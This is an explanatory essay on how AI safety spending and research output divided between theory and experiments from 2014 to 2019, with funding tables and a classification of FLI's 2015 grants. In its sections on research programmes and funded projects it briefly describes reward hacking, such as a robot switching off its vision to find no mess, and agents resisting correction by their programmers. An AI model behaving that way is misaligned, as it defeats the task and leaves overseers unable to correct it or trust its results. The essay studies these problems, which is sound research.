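# How AI safety money and papers were divided between theoretical and empirical research, 2014–2019

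## The claim of neglect and what would have to be counted

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Its theoretical researchers prove theorems, build formal models or argue about concepts, while its empirical researchers run a system or test people and report what happened. In 2014 two small institutes did nearly all of the field's work. By 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme of their own.

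"AI safety" can refer narrowly to work by people or groups who say they aim to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, or broadly to any research that makes AI systems more reliable, robust or understandable, whatever the motive. Work that makes an image classifier harder to fool fits the broad definition but often not the narrow one. Complaints about neglect usually concern the narrow field.

A few groups dominate the AI safety field's records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led at Oxford, mostly studied long-run strategy. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley in 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a grant round in 2015, mainly with Elon Musk's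 money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest grantmaker from about 2016. Three AI laboratories had small safety teams: DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, and Google Brain, Google's group for deep learning (the training of large neural networks).

The charge that the field neglected experiments comes mostly from people looking back. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the field had made. Nine said it had relied too much on abstract arguments about AI risk, and four made the same complaint about the research itself. "I think the theory-only projects of the past did not work that well," said one of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. But another interviewee, Evan Hubinger, argued that theory was the best anyone could do when MIRI was doing its most theoretical work, because nobody had a highly capable general-purpose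 model to experiment on.

The interviews took place in 2023 and early 2024. None of the 17 interviewees came from MIRI; the interviewer approached some of its staff, but none were available. The figures of nine and four are minimums, because not every theme came up in every conversation. They are decent evidence of the reputation early AI safety had by 2023, but weak evidence of what its researchers were doing in 2016.

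Two statements from the period are more modest and concern only MIRI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that MIRI had "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning". AI Impacts noted a year later that MIRI's 2014 agenda had put little emphasis on deep learning. MIRI was about half the field in 2014, so these remarks nearly applied to AI safety as a whole at that time, but this became less true as other groups appeared.

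Showing that experiments were scarce would also not show that the scarcity was bad. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a partial turn towards empirical work from about the time of OpenAI's founding. Ngo thinks the turn went badly, because much of the work that followed was called safety research but made AI systems more capable. Someone who agrees with Ngo could accept that the field neglected experiments and wish it had done even fewer.

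### Two research programmes

MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came to represent theoretical and empirical research respectively. Soares and Fallenstein started from the worry that a machine smarter than its makers would find strategies they had never imagined. Their small-scale example was a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection. It was meant to design an oscillator but instead produced a makeshift radio that used the tracks of a circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers. They argued that with much more powerful systems, good behaviour in tests would not be enough, and the designers would also need a formal account of why they expected the behaviour to continue.

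Soares and Fallenstein divided that account into a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but theoretical work on the statement can start at once. They compared the task to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess, which described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer could complete that search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify trust in any practical shortcut.

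One of their open problems, naturalized induction, gives the flavour. It begins with a puzzle that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. An agent receives a stream of bits from its environment, one at a time, and has to predict the next. Solomonoff's solution settles three things:

- The possible environments are all those that some computer program could generate.
- The agent gives more weight to simpler environments. In the usual version a program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it.
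- The agent's score depends on how well it predicts the next bit.

This defines an ideal learner that is outside the world it is learning about and interacts with it only through the stream of bits. A real machine is part of its world, so it should consider only environments that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein asked which environments these are, what should replace the weighting by simplicity, and how to score the agent. A solution would be a definition, perhaps with a theorem, and running a program would not settle any of these questions.

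The rest of the agenda is similar, covering decision theory, reasoning with limited deductive ability, reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, designs that tolerate their programmers' errors, and ways for a machine to learn what to value. Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics partly because few other people were working on them. They called program verification (proving that software does what its specification requires) "absolutely crucial" but left it out because an active community was already working on it.

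Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley, wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It could not keep asking people whether each object on the floor is rubbish (scalable oversight). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or take habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

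A designer might reward a robot for moving a box across a room when a vase is in the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every other thing the robot might damage. A more general fix is to penalize change itself, by subtracting from the reward an amount that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's present state and its initial state. This robot would avoid breaking the vase, but it would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. That works better, but standing still isn't a safe baseline for a robot that is holding something heavy. The result also depends on how distance is measured, since a spinning fan could count as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

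The reasoning up to this point is as abstract as MIRI's, but a programmer can build each of these penalties into an agent and watch what the agent does. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for all five problems. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recognizer on standard recordings, then checking whether its confidence still matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

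The distance between the two camps is easy to exaggerate. Both worried about reward hacking. Soares and Fallenstein warned that an agent whose reward depends on its observations has a motive to seize control of what it observes. The cleaning robot that disables its own vision is a specific case of this. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had earlier written papers on agent foundations. By 2016 MIRI had a second agenda, which Taylor's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented that year as a project on future systems that would have much in common with the machine learning of the time. The camps' funding also overlapped. An FLI grant supported Christiano's part in *Concrete Problems*, and two of his co-authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. Counting all of MIRI's output as theory and all of a company laboratory's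 output as experiment will therefore produce errors in both directions.

### Sorting the work

Sorting each piece of work by its main result is safer. Most results fall into four kinds, the first two theoretical and the last two empirical.

- Proof or formal model. Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), which MIRI lists among six papers in support of its agenda, is an attempt to put naturalized induction and a related problem into mathematical form.
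- Conceptual argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019) deals with much the same difficulty in ordinary prose. Its authors introduce Alexei, who plays a video game, sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. They set this tidy case against agents that are physical parts of their world, and mark out four areas in which nobody yet knows how such an agent would work.
- Toy-environment experiment. A toy environment is a very small simulated world, such as a grid of squares. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of them. In one task, which *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes, an agent has to get from one place to another without leaving its surroundings in a state that it cannot reverse. This is the vase again, on a grid.
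- Experiment with trained networks or with people. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* lists *Feature Visualization* among the results that Olah, one of the authors of *Concrete Problems*, had a part in. The researchers generated images that strongly activate a chosen part of an image-recognition network, in order to see what that part responds to.

Under this scheme, *Concrete Problems* counts as theoretical, even though it is the best-known call for empirical safety research. It reports no experiments, and its main result is a list of problems with arguments about how to attack them. A critic might want to classify it as empirical, or might doubt that experiments on a grid of squares reveal much about a large neural network, and enough such judgments can shift the totals.

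*Feature Visualization* raises the other difficulty, deciding whether a paper belongs to the field at all. The broad count includes it as AI safety because it makes neural networks more understandable, but whether the narrow count includes it depends on its authors' stated aims.

### Four meanings of neglect

The claim that experiments were neglected probably most often means that they received a small share of the money, researchers or papers in AI safety. Budgets, grant lists, headcounts and paper databases all provide evidence about this, but the share depends on what the total includes. If a field had ten people, with five working on strategy and policy, three on theory and two on experiments, experiments would have 20% of the field but 40% of its technical researchers. A record can also skew the share by leaving work out. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of the field's writing,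 barely covers interpretability or adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) because its author had not followed those areas. Both are heavily experimental, so a share calculated from the articles in that review would make the field look more theoretical than one that included them.

A critic may instead mean that the absolute amount of empirical research was small. In a field of four people, even half is only two, too few to run many experiments. Headcounts are the best measure here, preferably in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one. Spending is a worse measure because salaries differ so much. AI Impacts pointed out that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in its figures, without necessarily doing ten times the work. Since company laboratories did a good deal of the empirical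 research, spending is likely to overstate how much of it there was. Paper counts can also mislead, because a short conceptual essay and a year of experiments each count as one paper.

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree about whether the field ran fewer experiments than the opportunities of the time warranted. There is no record of the experiments that nobody ran, so the available evidence is when particular systems were released and what researchers at the time thought they could do with them. A commenter on the interview findings in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* thought that someone could have found ways to attack strong Go-playing programs soon after the release of Leela Zero in 2017, as the safety group FAR AI later did. The commenter also thought that interpretability research on narrower models could have started earlier.

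"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) also weakens Hubinger's defence, because the experiments it proposed needed no general-purpose model. But it partly supports the defence too, noting that side effects are much more likely in complex environments and that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, which may be why so few people had studied either problem. Hubinger's defence therefore looks strong for 2014 but much weaker for 2017. How much weaker depends on whether an experiment on a Go program teaches anything about far more general systems, which can't be determined by counting papers and money.

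Finally, neglect can mean that the safety groups did less than mainstream researchers were already doing. On some topics this is almost certainly true. Amodei and colleagues found a "large and diverse literature" on accidents in machine learning, with substantial earlier work on safe exploration and distributional shift but much less on side effects and reward hacking. Testing the comparison requires paper databases and citation records that cover the broad count. The funding figures from AI Impacts can't be used for this because they exclude people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons.

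This meaning of neglect also carries the least blame. A small group that wants to add something has good reason to avoid topics that hundreds of others are working on, and this was Soares and Fallenstein's stated policy. Comparison with machine learning as a whole can even support the opposite charge, that theory was neglected. In the discussion under the opening post of Ngo's series, *What just happened?*, one commenter protested that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to attempting a physics-like theory of intelligence, and that this effort was tiny compared with the work on improving deep learning.

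## Estimates of total spending

In early 2017 Sebastian Farquhar estimated the AI safety field's total spending since 2014. The estimate first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, and AI Impacts republished it as a guest post. Farquhar defined the field narrowly, including projects whose staff described them as focused on AI safety and projects that people in the field pointed to, but excluding near-term AI policy.

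Some of these organisations worked only partly on AI safety. For each one, Farquhar used its mix of projects to estimate what fraction of its work concerned AI safety, and counted that fraction of its budget. For example, an institute with a $2m annual budget and two of its five projects on AI safety would add $0.8m to the total.

Farquhar had no safety budgets for the companies, so Farquhar talked to some of their researchers and to people outside, then estimated how much time each researcher spent on safety. Farquhar multiplied the total by $300,000 a year, a figure that had to cover salary, overheads and computing power and that Farquhar admitted was very loose.

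The grants from FLI needed a different adjustment because universities take months to release such money and researchers then spend it over several years. FLI awarded the grants in 2015, and Farquhar assumed that the grantees spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. These percentages come from aggregate data, so they will be wrong for many individual grants. The last step was to sort the money by kind of work, using the abstracts of the FLI grants and the websites of the other projects.

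| Spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, academic | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy, ethics, outreach, rationality training | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 3.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

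(The 2017 items fall $0.03m short of the total that Farquhar gave.)

Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. In 2015, non-profit and company spending each grew by $0.70m. In 2016, academic spending grew by $1.22m and company spending by $0.90m, while non-profit spending grew by only $0.19m.

The table divides technical research by employer, not by method, so it shows the balance between theory and experiments only indirectly. The non-profit row is nearly all theory because MIRI was the only non-profit doing technical research. If all the company money paid for experiments, theory had 100% of technical spending in 2014 and 70% in 2015. In 2016 it had 39% if the academic grants were all experimental and 66% if they were all theoretical. Neither MIRI's work nor the companies' was all of one kind, so the true share could lie somewhat outside that range, but the fall from 2014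 is too large to be explained by a few misclassified projects.

### Two forecasts for 2017

Farquhar's article gives two totals for 2017, $9.09m in a table and $10.5m in the heading of a pie chart. Most of the $1.41m difference is rationality training by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that taught courses in clearer reasoning to people in AI safety, among others. CFAR had not published its financial estimates for 2017, so Farquhar gave no figure for it in the table and assumed $1m for the chart. The article does not explain the remaining $0.41m.

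The lower forecast is better for comparison with earlier years because it leaves out $1m for rationality training. The table lists nothing for such training in 2015, although CFAR spent $920,000 that year, and only $0.04m in 2016, so most of the apparent growth from adding $1m in 2017 would come from a change in what is counted. Forecast growth for 2017 is 39% without the $1m and 60% with it. Neither forecast includes FLI's second round of grants or the research centre that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was planning. Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess".

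### The cost of a company researcher

Dividing the industry row by $300,000 gives Farquhar's implied staff count, about 2.3 full-time equivalents in 2015 and 5.3 in 2016. The 2016 figure is close to the number of safety staff that DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had at the end of that year. It is probably too high as an average for the year, because most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived right at the end.

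The cost per head, however, is probably too low. An employer typically pays about 30% on top of gross salary in payroll taxes, insurance and pensions, and also pays for offices, travel and computers. On MIRI's tax returns, total expenses are 1.6 times wages. If a company researcher cost twice their salary, a cost of $300,000 would imply a salary of $150,000, which seems low for people the leading laboratories were competing to hire.

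Halving and doubling the figure shows how much depends on it. The other rows for 2016 stay as they were.

| Assumed cost per researcher | Industry, $m | All technical, $m | Total, $m | Non-profit share of technical | Industry share of technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.80 | 3.86 | 5.76 | 48% | 21% |
| $300,000 | 1.60 | 4.66 | 6.56 | 39% | 34% |
| $600,000 | 3.20 | 6.26 | 8.16 | 29% | 51% |

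The total changes by 12% in one direction and 24% in the other. Growth between 2015 and 2016 hardly changes (97%, 100% and 105%), because the same assumption applies in both years. This source of error is therefore unlikely to undermine the claim that the field doubled in 2016.

The split of spending between non-profits and companies is uncertain because it depends on the assumed cost per person at the companies, even with the same staff and experiments. If that cost was $150,000, non-profits spent more than twice as much on technical research as companies did, but if it was $600,000, companies spent more than all other groups combined.

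### Awards, spending and money counted twice

An award is money that a funder promises on a certain date, while spending is what the recipient uses in a given year. Farquhar used a schedule to estimate yearly spending from the FLI awards, which makes a large difference to the annual totals. If all $1.22m of academic spending in 2016 came from FLI, as most of it did, and this was 37% of the awards, then the awards were worth about $3.3m. Counting that whole sum in 2015, when FLI made the awards, would give totals of $6.6m for 2015 and $5.3m for 2016, so the field's spending would appear to fall in a year when it doubled.

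The problem grew with the size of the grants. In 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded FHI $13.4m to last three years. Some institutions also needed money long before they spent it. The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy and economics group at Oxford, could hire a researcher only once it had funding for the whole four- or five-year contract.

Adding up recommended grants can overstate what a fund paid. In 2019, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives mostly small grants for work on the distant future, recommended $300,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The charity that oversaw the fund approved only $150,000, and a private donor supplied the rest.

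Regranting creates the opposite risk of counting the same money more than once. The strategic AI research centre SAIRC received money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI, so it could have appeared under any of these three funders as well as under its own name. Farquhar counted it once, as part of FHI, but warned that other double counting might remain.

By 2019 money was passing through more organizations before it was spent. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helped Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give money away. Between December 2018 and November 2019 BERI made $1.62m in grants, including $600,000 to MIRI. MIRI's accounts already include whatever it spent of that $600,000, so adding BERI's grants to MIRI's spending would count up to $600,000 twice.

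BERI also gave about $2m to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose first round included $60,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI. An estimate could count that $60,000 four times, in Tallinn's donations, BERI's grants, the new fund's grants and GCRI's expenses. The simplest way to avoid this is to count money only when an organisation spends it on the work, and to leave out the donations and grants that funded it.

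### Rebuilding 2018 and 2019

That rule makes it possible to extend the series roughly, because several organisations told prospective donors what they had spent. Budget figures are easier to find than spending figures but much less reliable. At the end of 2018 CHAI expected to spend about $3m in 2019, and it spent $2.0m. MIRI estimated $4.8m and spent $6.0m, but its estimate left out the possible purchase of an office, so some of the excess may be unrelated to research. Ought, a new non-profit in San Francisco, projected about $1m and spent that amount.

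The three budgets add up to $8.8m, close to the actual spending of $9.0m, because their errors nearly cancel. They are adequate for estimating the total but badly misleading about the balance between theory and experiments. They put MIRI's spending at 1.6 times that of CHAI, whose work was closer to machine learning, when it was actually 3 times as much.

The company laboratories are harder, since no comparable figures exist for their safety teams. A range has to stand in for them, and its ends are assumptions and not findings. For 2018 it runs from 10 researchers at $300,000 each to 30 at $600,000:

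- 10 × $300,000 = $3.0m
- 30 × $600,000 = $18.0m

For 2019 it runs from 15 researchers to 40, at the same two costs:

- 15 × $300,000 = $4.5m
- 40 × $600,000 = $24.0m

The low ends of the ranges allow for modest hiring beyond the seven researchers that Farquhar's forecast implied for 2017. The higher cost corresponds to a salary of about $300,000, doubled to cover all other expenses.

| Spending on technical research, $ million | 2018 | 2019 |
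|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.75 | 6.0 |
| CHAI | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| Ought | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Company laboratories (assumed) | 3.0–18.0 | 4.5–24.0 |
| Total | 8.7–23.7 | 13.5–33.0 |

On these figures, technical spending in 2019 was about three to seven times the 2016 figure of $4.66m. Even the low totals may be too low, because the table leaves out university researchers outside CHAI, for whom there are grant lists but no accounts.

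Outside the companies, MIRI made up about two thirds of the spending in both years. CHAI's research was a mixture of theory and experiment, and Ought's was mostly experimental. Ought paid people to break hard questions into small pieces, answer the pieces separately and combine the answers, to see whether this could help humans check the work of a more capable machine. Spending by organisations that accepted donations therefore leaned towards theory. When the companies are included, MIRI's share of technical spending in 2019 could be anywhere from 18% to 44%.

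A total for the whole field should also include the groups that worked on strategy. AI Impacts, which does forecasting and publishes other people's estimates, spent about $0.3m in 2019. MIRI administered AI Impacts' finances, so MIRI's $6.0m could already include part of this. FHI did not disclose its spending, but the $13.4m award, spread evenly, would be about $4.5m a year, largely for AI safety. Adding both groups raises the 2019 range to $18m–38m.

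Three more organisations worked on AI among other subjects: GCRI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran a research group on how AI might cause suffering on a vast scale. Together they spent about $2.4m. Some fraction of that would count under Farquhar's method, and counting all of it raises the top of the range to $40m. The field therefore spent roughly three to six times as much in 2019 as in 2016.

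### Estimates from grant records

Total spending can also be estimated from what donors gave. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated funding for work on risks from AI at $40m in 2019. The estimate covers donors who identify with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, whose grants 80,000 Hours averaged over 2017–2019. Averaging matters because Open Philanthropy often paid for three or more years at once. Open Philanthropy listed 11 grants for AI risk in 2018 and four in 2019, but the four were worth more.

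80,000 Hours guessed that smaller donors gave $30m a year to long-term causes and building the movement, then divided this between causes based on its impressions. It described all its figures as extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved.

80,000 Hours' $40m covers only donations. The 2019 range, which adds up spending by organisation, happens to have the same upper end, but it includes what companies spent from their own funds, which could be more than half of that $40m. Without the companies, the organisations above spent at most about $16m in 2019, so donors appear to have given about $24m more than these organisations spent.

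Much of that gap probably arose because donors awarded money before recipients spent it. Near the end of 2019, MIRI, CHAI and Ought held almost $16m between them in cash and pledges. Open Philanthropy also gave $55m in 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy think tank. If 80,000 Hours counted that grant under AI, averaging it over three years would account for $18m of the $40m, even though the think tank had barely opened and did no technical safety research. The $40m is a reasonable guess at what donors were committing each year, but it is a poor estimate of what researchers had to spend and an even worse basis for calculating the share that went to experiments.

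In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put spending on work on risks from AI in 2020 at between $10m and $50m. A range that wide is easier to defend than a single number, but it is too wide to show whether the field was still growing.

Adding up grant databases for later years also risks counting some money twice and leaves out company spending. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so a total that includes both has to subtract the overlap. A rough calculation from team sizes and salaries puts spending on the safety teams of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture at $32m in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave about $46m for AI safety.

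All of these sums are small by current standards. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said in September 2026 that it had committed $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for such projects. This is more than fifty times Farquhar's total for the entire field in 2016, though Coefficient Giving's figure is for awards and Farquhar's is for spending. Coefficient Giving's public database shows only $324.3m for its whole AI fund in 2025, so even for one donor in a recent year, the published grants add up to less than the donor's own total.

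## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

FLI published the amount of every award and a summary of every project in its 2015 round, the field's first open call for proposals. This makes it easier to see what kind of research the money paid for, which is hard to tell from spending totals alone.

The round grew out of a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Many leading AI researchers signed an open letter from the same month calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk, who said the signatures had persuaded him, then gave $10m for such research, and FLI invited proposals for about $6m of it.

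FLI offered grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects of up to three years, and $500,000 to $2m for a policy research centre. Applicants first sent a summary of a few hundred words. A panel chose the most promising, and those applicants had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

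According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers requested a total of $105m. On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight, who received about 6% of the total requested.

FLI's call for proposals, which it reprinted in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, required projects to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI also wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, and warned that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from government science agencies or company research budgets. That condition probably counted against ordinary machine learning experiments, which those funders already supported.

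### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000. GiveWell explained why in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). After reading the first-round applications, Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that $6m would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. They also worried that good researchers who wrote long proposals and got nothing might lose interest in AI safety.

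The terms of Musk's gift also made one-year projects a problem, because FLI had to pay out his $6m at $2m a year for three years. Every one-year project FLI accepted would use some of the first year's money and leave the same amount idle in the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could cover the shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

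About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Dario Amodei, later a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sat on the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four won grants. With so few projects, one reviewer's preferences could noticeably change the mix of research.

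The funders and applicants also knew one another well. GiveWell disclosed that one applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and that MIRI's former executive director was on GiveWell's staff. The reviewers were less separate from the existing field than "peer review" might suggest, though these ties don't show that the panel was biased.

### Why the totals differ

Different accounts put the round at $11m, $7.1m, "nearly $7m" or $6.5m. The $11m figure comes from the title of FLI's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and combines about $7m for the 37 winners with $4m of Musk's gift that FLI was holding for later.

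FLI's annual reports for 2015 and 2016 both put the grants at $7.1m, but the 37 amounts listed in the 2015 report add up to $6,704,830. The $7.1m may be roughly what FLI had available, since Musk's first $6m and Open Philanthropy's contribution add up to $7.19m.

These amounts are FLI's recommendations to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the grants, usually in yearly instalments. Some grants may have changed after the announcement, which could explain why FLI later gave the total as $6.5m. The itemised $6.70m is the best basis for classifying the awards, but it is not a record of what the grantees received. They had received a little over $2m by the autumn of 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016).

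### Sorting the 37 grants

The classification below applies the earlier definitions of theoretical and empirical work to what each applicant said the project would produce. Many of the projects are hard to place, so the rules matter:

- Strategy, law and ethics covers projects whose product is a forecast, advice or rules for people. A project to build ethical rules into a machine is technical.
- Theoretical projects promised no experiments. Software for verifying other software belongs here because its product is a proof.
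- Empirical projects include those that promised mainly to build a working system.
- Mixed projects promised substantial amounts of both. A learning algorithm with a mathematical guarantee is mixed, because someone has to prove the guarantee and someone has to run the algorithm to see how well it works. So is a design whose author did not say whether proofs or experiments would support it.

Four grants paid for meetings or teaching and have a row of their own.

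| Class | Grants | Amount | Share of round | Lead researchers ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical technical | 7 | $1,112,563 | 17% | Rossi 275, Fallenstein 250, Parkes 200, Platzer 200, Aiken 101, Weller 50, Kumar 37 |
| Empirical technical | 6 | $735,224 | 11% | Veloso 200, Steunebrink 197, Li 122, Rubinstein 99, Herd 98, Sotala 20 |
| Mixed technical | 10 | $1,959,096 | 29% | Russell 343, Liang 255, Ermon 250, Evans 227, Conitzer 200, Dietterich 200, Weld 200, Ziebart 134, Ouyang 100, Christiano 50 |
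| Strategy, law and ethics | 10 | $2,449,140 | 37% | Bostrom 1,500, Wellman 200, Roff 137, Wooldridge 125, Cotton-Barratt 120, Asaro 117, Baum 100, Webb 76, Grace 49, Selman 25 |
| Meetings and teaching | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | Wallach 180, Salamon 112, Steinhardt 88, Vardi 69 |

Technical research received $3.81m. Of this, 29% went to theoretical projects, 19% to empirical ones and just over half to mixed ones. If the mixed projects divided their effort evenly, about 55% of the technical money went to theory and 45% to empirical work. Theory's share would be 29% if the mixed projects were all empirical, and 81% if they were all theoretical.

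Among the unmixed projects, theory's lead over experiments depends on how formal verification is classified. Three of the seven theoretical projects, led by Alex Aiken, André Platzer and Ramana Kumar, were about formal verification, and all three involved writing software. If they were counted as empirical for that reason, $337,563 would move from theory to experiments, and experiments would lead by 28% to 20%.

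The classification of two of the strategy projects is also debatable. Michael Wellman planned to simulate automated traders to find weaknesses in financial markets, which is an empirical method, but his purpose was to design market rules and regulation. Bart Selman planned to use complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem needs, to predict how quickly AI might pass human level. His method was theoretical, but the project is classed as strategy because its intended product was a forecast rather than a theorem.

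### Six of the projects

MIRI's $250,000 grant funded work, led by Benja Fallenstein, on the agenda that Soares and Fallenstein had published the year before. One aim was a better mathematical model of a "corrigible" agent, one that does not resist when its programmers try to correct it. An agent that only pursues its current goal has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone gives it a different one. Another aim was to formalize the problem of translating a goal that people state in terms of one model of the world into the different model that a machine learns. Fallenstein compared the work to the rocket equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket to reach space.

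The panel also gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, whose proposal rejected much of this approach. Steunebrink shared the concern about machines that rewrite themselves, but argued that proofs of their safety rest on idealized assumptions and run into logical paradoxes. Steunebrink instead proposed a system that makes small, reversible changes to itself, tests them against experience and drops the ones that fail.

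Owain Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people value from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose optimally. Under that assumption, a driver who takes a slow road because they don't know a faster one would appear to prefer slow roads, and someone who procrastinates would appear to want the delay. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for ignorance and inconsistency, and planned to test on real data whether the inferred preferences matched people's own accounts. The project counts as mixed because it also included the theoretical question of whether such a method could ever learn the whole of human values.

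Percy Liang's project at Stanford, for $255,160, dealt with machine learning systems that fail without warning when conditions change. Ordinary training looks for a model with a low average error on data like the training data. Liang proposed to train for the worst case instead. If S is a set of situations that the system might plausibly meet, the aim is to choose the model θ that solves

min over θ of [ max over Q in S of (average error of θ in situation Q) ].

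A model trained this way may do slightly worse in familiar conditions, but its error is bounded across all of S. That bound isn't guaranteed outside S, so Liang also planned a check that would run while the system was in use, detect when its assumptions had failed and switch to a safe fallback.

Platzer, at Carnegie Mellon, had written KeYmaera, a program for proving that a machine with both software and moving parts will stay within safe limits. Researchers had already used it to analyse ACAS X, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft, but the analysis took a lot of work. The $200,000 grant was meant to make such proofs less laborious for systems that contain AI. The project counts as theoretical under the rules above, but it has little in common with agent foundations. Only MIRI's project and Kumar's, on machines that reason about their own successors, were close to MIRI's agenda.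 Together they received $286,750, about a quarter of the theoretical money and less than 8% of all the technical money.

The largest grant, $1.5m or 22% of the round, went to the strategy centre, SAIRC, which Nick Bostrom led. It was more than four times as large as the next largest. FHI at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were to run SAIRC jointly, developing policies for governments and companies to adopt before AI surpassed human abilities. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the money was for "policy and technical research", so some of the $1.5m belongs in the technical rows, but nobody has published a breakdown.

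### An open call and its mix

Nineteen of the 23 technical grants went to people at universities. The recipients included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Manuela Veloso, its past president; and Francesca Rossi, who headed the main international AI conference. Most of these recipients had established research programmes in ordinary computer science, where one project commonly includes both a theorem and an experiment. This is probably why so many grants fall in the mixed class, and why the round differs so much from MIRI's work at the time, which was nearly all theory.

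The grants also help narrow the earlier estimate that theory received 39% to 66% of technical spending in 2016. If academic spending had the same mix as FLI's technical grants outside MIRI, theory's share was between 46% and 60%.

FLI expected to spend roughly 50% on computer science, 35% on policy, law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but did not fix these shares in advance. The actual figures were 57%, 37% and 7%, fairly close to the plan except on education. FLI had no expected split between theory and experiments, although it named formal verification as one of four areas of computer science it wanted to support.

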